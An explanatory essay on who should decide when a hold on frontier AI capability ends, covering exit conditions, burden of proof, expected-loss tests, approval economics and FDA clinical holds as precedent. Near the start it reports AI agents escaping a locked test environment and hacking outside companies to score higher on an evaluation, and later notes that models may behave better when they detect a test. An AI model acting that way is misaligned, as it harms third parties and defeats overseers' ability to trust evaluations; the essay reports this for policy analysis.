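# Who decides when a hold on AI capability ends, and who must prove what

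## What is a capability hold, and what does ending one involve?

A capability hold is a rule or agreement that developers will not build AI systems above a stated level of capability until someone lifts the hold. That level, the ceiling, can be a level of skill or a stand-in for skill, such as the computing power used to train a model. A hold also has exit conditions, which are stated facts that somebody must establish before work above the ceiling may start again. The exit conditions matter at least as much as the ceiling because they determine whether a hold lasts for months or decades, but people who argue about slowing AI down tend to argue about the ceiling.

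The developers in question are the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two events in the summer of 2026 gave them reason to consider restraint. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,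 said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI made the decision to pause and was also responsible for deciding when to resume.

### Holds, pauses, pacing and bans

A capability hold cannot end properly until somebody judges that it is time, which makes it harder to run than a fixed-length pause or a permanent ban. A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, and work resumes without anyone having to show that anything has become safer. The best-known request for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, was for at least six months. A permanent ban has no end, so nobody has to judge when to lift it.

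Pacing is a looser idea. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level come into being within a jurisdiction. In one detailed version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify the figures, and cap the share used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, by about a year. Such a cap delays systems without prohibiting any. Someone must still have the authority to raise or lower it, so pacing replaces one large decision with a series of smaller ones. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a halt followed by a restart from a worse position would be a blunder,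 and finds pacing more promising, but concedes that "no one knows what that means".

### Why stop at a middle level

The usual case for a hold rests on the idea that some AI is good enough to help make later AI safe but still too weak to do catastrophic harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, called this range the "sweet spot" in *AI for AI safety* (2025). Systems in it could radically improve safety work but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes three abilities: building new capabilities safely, measuring and forecasting risk, and "capability restraint", which means holding development back when safety requires it. A hold uses capability restraint, but ending one well depends on measuring risk, which could easily be the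 weakest of the three.

There is some evidence that current models can do useful safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, the trial helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks extra time is worth more now than in 2023. He compares slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment, the problem of making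 AI pursue the goals its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The sweet spot may not exist. Carlsmith is unsure that anyone will get to use it and doubts that it would last long. Some sceptics go further and think that a system able to solve alignment but unable to rebel successfully would be unstable at best. One reply is that the held systems need not do all of the work. They could do a good deal of useful work under close human control well before anyone could safely hand the research over to them. That seems right, but the ceiling is still hard to set because there is no agreed test for either the lower or the upper limit of the sweet spot.

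A hold at such a level needs a way to end because it exists to allow the research that would make further development safe. Its protection may also weaken over time. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic observes, and a developer that continues in secret while others stop could take the lead. Spies can also steal algorithms from a company that has stopped using them. And a developer with no prospect of the hold ending has little commercial reason to pay for the safety research.

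### Three jobs

Ending a hold requires someone to write the exit conditions, someone to assess whether the evidence meets them, and someone with decision authority. Decision authority is the legal or agreed power to make the formal finding that the conditions are met (certification) and let work resume. One body could fill all three roles, or three bodies could each fill one.

The jobs require different qualifications. A parliament can decide how much risk the public should bear, but few of its members could interpret the raw results of a model evaluation. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices, can interpret those results but was not elected to accept risks on the public's behalf.

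The wording of the condition for ending a hold also shifts power among the people who draft it, assess whether it has been met, and make the final decision. If the drafters write "the model succeeds at fewer than 5% of these tasks", the assessor only takes a measurement, and the final decision is little more than a signature. A condition such as "the model is safe" leaves the assessor to settle nearly everything, regardless of who signs.

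### The closed swimming pool

A town pool can illustrate the remaining terms. Several swimmers have fallen ill, and a rule written by the council requires the pool to close until the water is safe. A laboratory tests the water, and the town's health officer decides when to reopen the pool.

The *burden of proof* is the duty to make the case, and it determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the pool's test results are inconclusive, the pool stays shut if the operator must show that the water is clean, but opens if the health officer must show that it is dirty. The *standard of proof* is how strong the case must be, such as one clean sample or clean samples every day for two weeks.

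The *default* determines what happens when nobody makes a ruling. For example, the health officer might resign and the town might not appoint a successor. If the closure lasts until someone lifts it, the pool stays shut indefinitely. If it expires after thirty days, the pool reopens on day thirty-one even though nobody has checked the water.

To get the hold lifted, the operator might put together a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, the operator of a swimming pool might argue that a faulty chlorine pump made people ill, that a fitter has replaced it, and that every sample since has come back clean, so the pool is safe for an ordinary summer crowd. This argument would not cover a crowd three times the size.

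The officer can make two kinds of mistake. A *false approval* opens a pool that is still contaminated, and more people fall ill. A *false refusal* keeps a clean pool shut, which can also cause harm if the town's children swim in the river instead.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or else halt development. Westover worries that such a scheme could pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. He worries more that auditors would approve models that aren't safe. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects commercial pressure to get weak cases approved.

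Writers disagree sharply about how bad a false refusal would be. A pseudonymous writer, wolajacy (2026), argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment momentum drives AI progress in the short run, that a pause would break it, and that restarting would be difficult. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of never restarting is low, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. Grace has the stronger argument here. wolajacy accepts that computing hardware would keep improving during a pause, so the funding argument supports a slow restart more than it supports no restart. However, the funding argument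 has little bearing on a hold that persists because officials never sign the release.

### What current proposals leave open

The proposal closest to a true hold is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. Fortune (2025) covered its release, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They say it should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition therefore continues by default, and whoever wants to lift it must show that both conditions are met. The signatories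 name no one to certify either condition.

Someone has to certify that both conditions have been met. A survey of AI researchers and a vote of national science academies could easily give different answers about consensus, and experts may disagree for years about a forecast that something *will* go safely. Public buy-in is also hard to measure. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count everyone without an opinion as an opponent. A developer with a friendlier pollster could count the same people as supporters.

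One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description sounds like ordinary licensing, but the proposal has no office to issue the licenses.

Anthropic came closest to stating the gap. Near the end of their June 2026 text, Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they do not propose answers. The text favours having the *option* to slow or pause. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped. Fortune (2026) overstated this position when it described the company as urging an industrywide pause.

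The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 is about building such an option. Its signatories ask Washington to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. They do not want anyone to slow down yet, and they set no ceiling or exit conditions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

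That restraint drew in people who would have refused to sign a stronger text, and it let them sign while wanting different things. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates", which is a fear of false refusal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. His comparison puts the burden of proof on the builders, an issue the letter does not address.

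In his September essay, Amodei calls for pacing, which he writes "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan begins with evaluators embedded in each company, followed by common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In setting out the plan, he does not say who could overrule a company that thought it had taken long enough. Karpf (2026) challenges this omission in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent for embedded evaluators, but they work inside banks because the government requires it. Karpf expects monitors without that government backing to be captured by the industry.

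Amodei (2026) partly answers the objection in his follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now outlines legislation. In passages quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei would let the government block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk. He would also require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

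The waiting period is a pause of fixed length that an agency could extend into something like a hold. Its default favours the developer, because the wait runs out if the agency does nothing. The power to block also seems to favour the developer, since the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could act. Lifland, by contrast, wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, so doubt would keep the stop in place. Both men think the government should be able to block a model, but they disagree about which side unclear evidence should favour.

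### What is in force in December 2026

No capability hold is in force. The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that frontier developers should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor under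 the accord can report that a control has failed, but the four layers include no outside body with the power to stop development or allow it to resume.

Washington also has a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but it has kept the rules from the public, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Bills that would give a regulator real powers are pending in Congress, and treaties that would halt development until it can proceed safely exist only as drafts.

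The only existing restraint comes from the companies. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capability would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic set the length of the wait itself, and no law prevents it from ending the experiment.

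## Who should have to prove their case, and to what standard?

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait without persuading anyone, but the drafters of a capability hold must decide who has to prove their case. Under a *developer burden*, a company that wants to resume must show that resuming is safe. Under a *regulator burden*, it may resume unless the authorities show that resuming is dangerous.

### When the burden matters

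Suppose a legislature will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and its assessors report their estimate as a range. If the range is 0.1% to 0.5%, the hold ends no matter who bears the burden of proof, because even the highest estimate is below the limit. If the range is 3% to 10%, the hold continues no matter who bears the burden. But if the range is 0.2% to 4%, neither side can prove its case, so the hold continues if the developer bears the burden and ends if the regulator does.

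The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how often that happens. If a side only has to show that its claim is more likely than not, the burden decides the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Hardly any case will meet a standard close to certainty, so the burden then decides nearly every outcome. Someone who demands "near-certain" safety, or "clear evidence" of danger, is therefore also arguing about who should win by default.

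With AI, the evidence will probably be inconclusive in most cases, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model more capable than any yet built will escape human control.

### Why developers might have to prove safety

Developers hold most of the evidence. They have the model, the training records and the logs of whatever went wrong, and they have the money to produce more. If the regulator had to prove that a model is dangerous, a company could win by staying ignorant, because the case is harder to prove when less is known about the model. Putting the burden on the developer makes missing evidence count against the company instead.

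The two mistakes also differ in how easily officials can correct them. If officials wrongly refuse to approve a system, they can reverse the decision a year later, having delayed it by a year. But they may get no second chance if they wrongly approve a system that then escapes control.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns these points into a proposal. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and developers would have to show that their practices keep every risk below its ceiling. The paper's example ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control or for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. A clean record would not be enough to prove safety, and the paper cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and thought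 a poorly understood fault was a warning even if earlier flights had survived it.

An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless developers supplied affirmative evidence of safety. Numerical standards are easy to get wrong, however. *Taking control* gives the US nuclear regulator's limit as a chance of less than 0.1% that a reactor raises cancer risks for its neighbours, but the regulator's 0.1% is a share of other risks that people already face, as Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote about reactor accidents. Their own example ceilings are ambiguous, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each year, to each model or to all AI development for all time, and those would be very different rules.

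Carlsmith also puts the burden on developers. If a company is going to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks it's reasonable to expect a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that the company had met clear standards.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that developers will not necessarily be careful enough just because a catastrophe would kill them too. In that model, risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger ones. An honest developer could therefore consider a system "safe enough" at a much higher level of risk than the public would.

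Placing the burden of proof on developers is one form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the science is certain. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. In 1998, scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted a stronger version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Both versions would let a government start a hold under uncertainty, but only the Wingspread version settles who has to make the case for ending it.

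### Why regulators might have to prove danger

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because acting and refusing to act both carry unproven risks. An official who followed such a version strictly could neither resume AI development, which might cause a catastrophe, nor continue a hold, which might leave people to die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure.

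Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He still defends a narrower principle for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, provided that officials also consider the downsides of avoiding it. Superintelligence seems to fit that description. His critique is therefore a stronger objection to ignoring the downsides of a hold than to the hold itself.

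Another complaint is that nobody can prove a negative. Wasil and colleagues partly avoid this objection by asking for low risk rather than no risk, but proving that a risk is very low is still hard. A developer that relied on testing alone would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can run that many trials of whether a superintelligence seizes power, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it.

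Regulators would have the same trouble proving danger. They cannot demonstrate a new kind of disaster before it happens, so holding them to a strict standard of proof would let almost anything through. If neither side can meet its burden, whoever assigns the burden determines the outcome.

A more serious argument for ending a hold early is that delay costs lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve human lives, and he asks what would be best for people alive today. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable, and he then adds factors that the simple model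 leaves out. He still concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

For many settings of Bostrom's models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the words of the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with the caveat that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. One critic, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A better objection is that the models leave out people who do not exist yet. Someone who gives those people any substantial weight will accept much less risk than Bostrom's patient would.

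Delay may also help rivals. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead over their competitors, and some market power, to afford costly safety measures. He expects that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He is arguing against a company stopping alone, so his argument has less force against a hold that binds every developer in a country, although foreign rivals could still catch up.

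Irving (2026) gives a partial answer in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, where he defends conditional pauses, in which a company stops training first but resumes if its pause does not lead others to stop. The condition for ending the pause is therefore about others' behaviour rather than safety. Irving admits that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

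Carlsmith gives an example in which the case for rushing depends on what a rival does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. So fear of rivals is a good reason to let a hold end if others break it, but a weaker reason to refuse a hold that others would join. It has little to do with who should have to prove that a model is safe.

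### Would a hold ever end?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions, with no predictable end date, that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten extra years. His main reason concerns the standard of proof. Many people most fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. If companies must strictly prove that their systems have no hidden intentions, Barnett doubts that they could do it within decades, so officials would keep extending the pause.

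He also gives historical examples. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. Bans on human cloning have no end in sight. Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, including biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 US pause on "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

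In both of those research halts, someone wrote rules for starting again. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA work in 1976, and the US government published a review framework when it lifted the virus pause in 2017. Barnett also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as long-lasting, but that case is less clear than he suggests. Although the moratorium led to a treaty in 1963, the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, so a halt can fail by collapsing as well as by lasting too long.

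Katja Grace's November 2026 post responds to people around her rather than to Barnett, but it rejects the same conclusion. Besides comparing the situation to a man on fire, she argues that the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule next to those of under-regulating it. She also finds it odd to sacrifice so much now because future people might fail to restart AI development. People who do so treat themselves as much more capable of acting than their successors, and keep power in the hands of people today.

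Grace is persuasive about people wanting to restart, but that does not meet an exit condition. A willing majority could be unable to end the hold for a long time if the law demands proof that nobody can supply, or if a treaty needs the consent of a country that prefers the hold. Barnett is more persuasive about this risk, though his argument counts more against an impossible standard than against a hold. He was open to licences for deploying powerful systems.

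Barnett also worries that a pause would prolong itself. Hardware would keep improving, so developers could train much bigger models on the day the pause ended. He thinks society might foresee this sudden jump and refuse to allow it. The build-up of unused capacity is known as an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but technologies are rarely banned while their main ingredient keeps getting cheaper, so the lack of precedents does not show that an overhang could not happen. A hold could also raise its ceiling in steps rather than all at once.

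Carlsmith doubts that a hold could last for decades, because too many groups could eventually build AI in secret. He thinks never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he does not think that option will be available. If he is right, a hold with an impossible exit condition is more likely to end with somebody breaking it than to last forever. That would be worse than an orderly release, because the first to resume would be those who cared least about the rules.

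### When is more waiting worth it?

A simple calculation can separate a hold that has lasted too long from one that should continue. Let *p* be the chance that resuming now causes a catastrophe, and *q* the chance if everyone waits one more period, such as a year, and then resumes. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *D* the cost of waiting for that period. Resuming now has an expected loss of *pL*, while waiting has an expected loss of *qL* + *D*. Resuming now beats waiting when

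(*p* − *q*)*L* < *D*.

This is the waiting test. Suppose *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 2, so a catastrophe is 500 times as bad as a year's delay. If a year of safety research would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, waiting avoids an expected loss of 10 and causes a loss of 2, so the hold should continue. If the research would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 1, which is less than the loss from the delay, so work should resume even though a 0.3% risk remains.

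The waiting test has a serious gap because it compares resuming now with resuming later and leaves out never resuming. Suppose research stalls with the risk of catastrophe stuck at 20%. Waiting no longer reduces the risk, so *p* − *q* is zero, and the test favours resuming at once. It therefore needs to be paired with a benefit test, which requires *pL* to be less than *B*, the benefit of ever resuming. If *B* is 150, the stalled project fails the benefit test, because its expected loss is 200.

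| Risk now (*p*) | Risk after a year (*q*) | Loss avoided by waiting, (*p* − *q*)*L* | Loss expected from resuming, *pL* | Result if *D* = 2 and *B* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10 | 20 | Wait |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 1 | 3 | Resume |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 200 | Do not resume |

Without the benefit test, the rule would also give a developer that wanted the hold to end a reason to let its safety research stall, since it could pass the waiting test that way.

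Looking only one year ahead can also mislead. Suppose the risk will stay at 20% for two years and then fall to 5% in the third, when a slow project succeeds. Waiting three years would lose 6 and avoid an expected loss of 150. An official who checked only the next twelve months would see no progress and miss this. A sensible official would compare ending the hold now with every length of wait that might be worthwhile.

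The numbers so far are invented, but Carlsmith offers rough estimates of real ones. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and this risk, he calculates that another year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by a minimum of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

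Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is over the value of *D*. Bostrom puts the average person's annual risk of death at 2.5%, assuming people have about 40 years left to live, and Carlsmith thinks that figure is too high. On Bostrom's figure, a year of waiting would have to reduce catastrophe risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If humanity's survival matters most, Carlsmith's 0.1 percentage points would be enough. The required rates of progress therefore differ by a factor of 25, even without any disagreement about safety tests.

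The same figures are a reason to doubt very strict exit conditions. Once the risk from AI is below 0.1%, another year of waiting cannot reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, so even the more patient version of the calculation favours resuming. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000, which Wasil and colleagues use as an example, is a hundred times stricter. Carlsmith warns against standards of this sort, such as formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because people are exposed to other dangers while they wait. The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "broad scientific consensus" before anyone lifts a prohibition, may set a standard close to that. However, Carlsmith's figures overstate the case for resuming, since superintelligence would probably not remove every other danger at once and might create new ones.

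A real hold would carry risks that this arithmetic leaves out. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power, for example if governments merged all advanced AI work into one project, or if one country used military dominance to stop everyone else. He also worries that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian states, and that a badly run hold would cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

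Some of these harms grow with time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a hold, but *D* would still tend to rise. Another year of waiting might be clearly worthwhile at the start of a hold but not by its fourth year, even if safety research were going just as well. Carlsmith accepts the awkward consequence that the right safety standard may change if unapproved projects are catching up.

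Someone must still bear the burden of proof, because officials would have to estimate *p*, *q*, *D* and *B*, and all four are open to dispute. But the tests do show what each side should have to prove. A developer should have to show that the risk is worth taking, not only that delay would cause large losses. Evidence that some risk remains is not enough for a regulator, who should also have to show that another year would reduce it.

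### How approval rules change the evidence

Someone has to pay for the evidence, and the rules on proof affect whether anyone will. Economists have studied this problem mostly with drug companies in mind.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research little by little and an evaluator who decides whether to approve the result. The company continues while the chance of approval justifies the expense, and gives up if the findings look bad enough. If the evaluator will approve as soon as the evidence favors approval, the company has no reason to continue its research past that point. An evaluator who commits in advance to a higher standard can get more research out of the company. But if the standard is too high, the company abandons projects that further work might have shown to be good.

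A stricter standard for ending a capability hold does not always lead to more safety research. A developer that sees no realistic way to meet the exit conditions may cut its safety team and wait for a friendlier government. But if officials quietly relax the conditions when a company gets close, companies will learn to do just enough to get close.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that society can do best by leaving the decision to the company when research is expensive enough. That result would be hard to apply to AI, because regulators can withdraw a drug after it has harmed some patients but may have no such remedy for an AI system that has escaped control.

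*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) studies what happens when a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million, and a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug brings in $5 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same test brings in $50 million on average, so a company can profit by submitting drugs that it knows don't work. The regulator's standard is the same in both cases, but the higher value of approval leads companies to submit more useless drugs, so more of the drugs that pass are useless.

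A frontier AI company would stand to gain a great deal from permission to resume. If that permission were worth $50 billion and a safety evaluation cost $50 million, a purely self-interested developer would be better off submitting an unsafe model unless its chance of passing were below 0.1%. Repeated attempts increase the risk, since an unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

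Real developers have other reasons for restraint, including lawsuits and their own survival, so this calculation underestimates how cautious they will be. It is still a sound basis for designing a test. The regulator can demand stronger evidence as the reward for approval grows. It can also discourage developers that privately expect to fail from applying, for instance by charging for each application or requiring a long wait after a failed one.

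## How do drug regulators decide what may proceed?

A hold on AI capability would create applicants similar to the drug companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with for decades. These companies pay for the evidence about their own products, know more about those products than the officials who judge them, and can earn billions if a product is approved. The FDA can order a *clinical hold*, which stops an experiment on people until the company has answered the agency's objections. This is probably the closest existing procedure to a hold on AI development.

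### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA an investigational new drug application with its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The federal rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987, as amended to June 2026) allow testing to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

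Drug trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to about 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they look for a benefit in patients, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 enrols from several hundred to several thousand people, and officials use its results to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. Researchers move to a larger phase only after earlier results have given some reason to test the drug on more people.

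The company then applies to sell the drug. FDA doctors and statisticians review the trial data and aim to finish an ordinary application in about ten months. They may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the agency does not have to follow the vote. It then approves the drug or sends a letter explaining why it will not.

The FDA issues fewer refusals than approvals. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts just under 56 approvals of novel products a year on average over the past decade, and 157 refusal letters in total over the same period. Companies abandon most weak drugs before applying, so the higher number of approvals does not mean the FDA is lenient. A refused company can apply again. Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that one cancer treatment had just received its third rejection.

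### How the default changed

American law once let new drugs go on sale unless the FDA intervened, as it now lets trials begin. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted, though the agency could extend the wait to 180 days.

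In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the safety evidence was thin. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60-day review period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, but the company had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, which did not require the FDA's permission.

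Under the 1962 amendments, companies could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA explicitly approved it, and they had to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. The amendments also strengthened the agency's control over experiments on people.

Under the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026, much as under the 1938 law, the work goes ahead if the agency does nothing. Such a rule could work with a reviewer as stubborn as Kelsey, but not if the agency was short of staff or its leaders preferred not to look for problems.

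A small drug trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but a drug may not be sold until the FDA approves it. Emergency medicine trials that enrol patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious, are an exception to the 30-day rule. They may not start until the FDA authorises them in writing, however long that takes. Most people whom a dangerous AI system could harm would not have agreed to the experiment either, so the emergency rule is a better model than the 30-day rule for work above a capability ceiling.

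### The clinical hold

A clinical hold can delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. Nobody new may receive the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

The agency can put a phase 1 trial on hold if volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It can also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the document that describes the drug to them is misleading, or if the application has too little information to assess the risks. The same applies if a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes people because they could have children. In phases 2 and 3, the agency can also put a trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

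The burden of proof falls largely on the company, even though the trial starts after 30 days if officials do nothing. Officials can stop it without showing that the drug is dangerous if they find that the company has not given them enough information to judge. One example in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* is a product whose impurities the company has not defined well enough for anyone to assess the hazard.

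Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. It can then impose a hold by telephone, but it must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), an FDA manual for staff who review most drugs, says the letter must give the specific reasons and the steps the company has to take. Staff must also state that any lesser complaints are not part of the hold. The company therefore learns in writing, within a month, what it must do to end the hold. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence have not offered AI developers as much.

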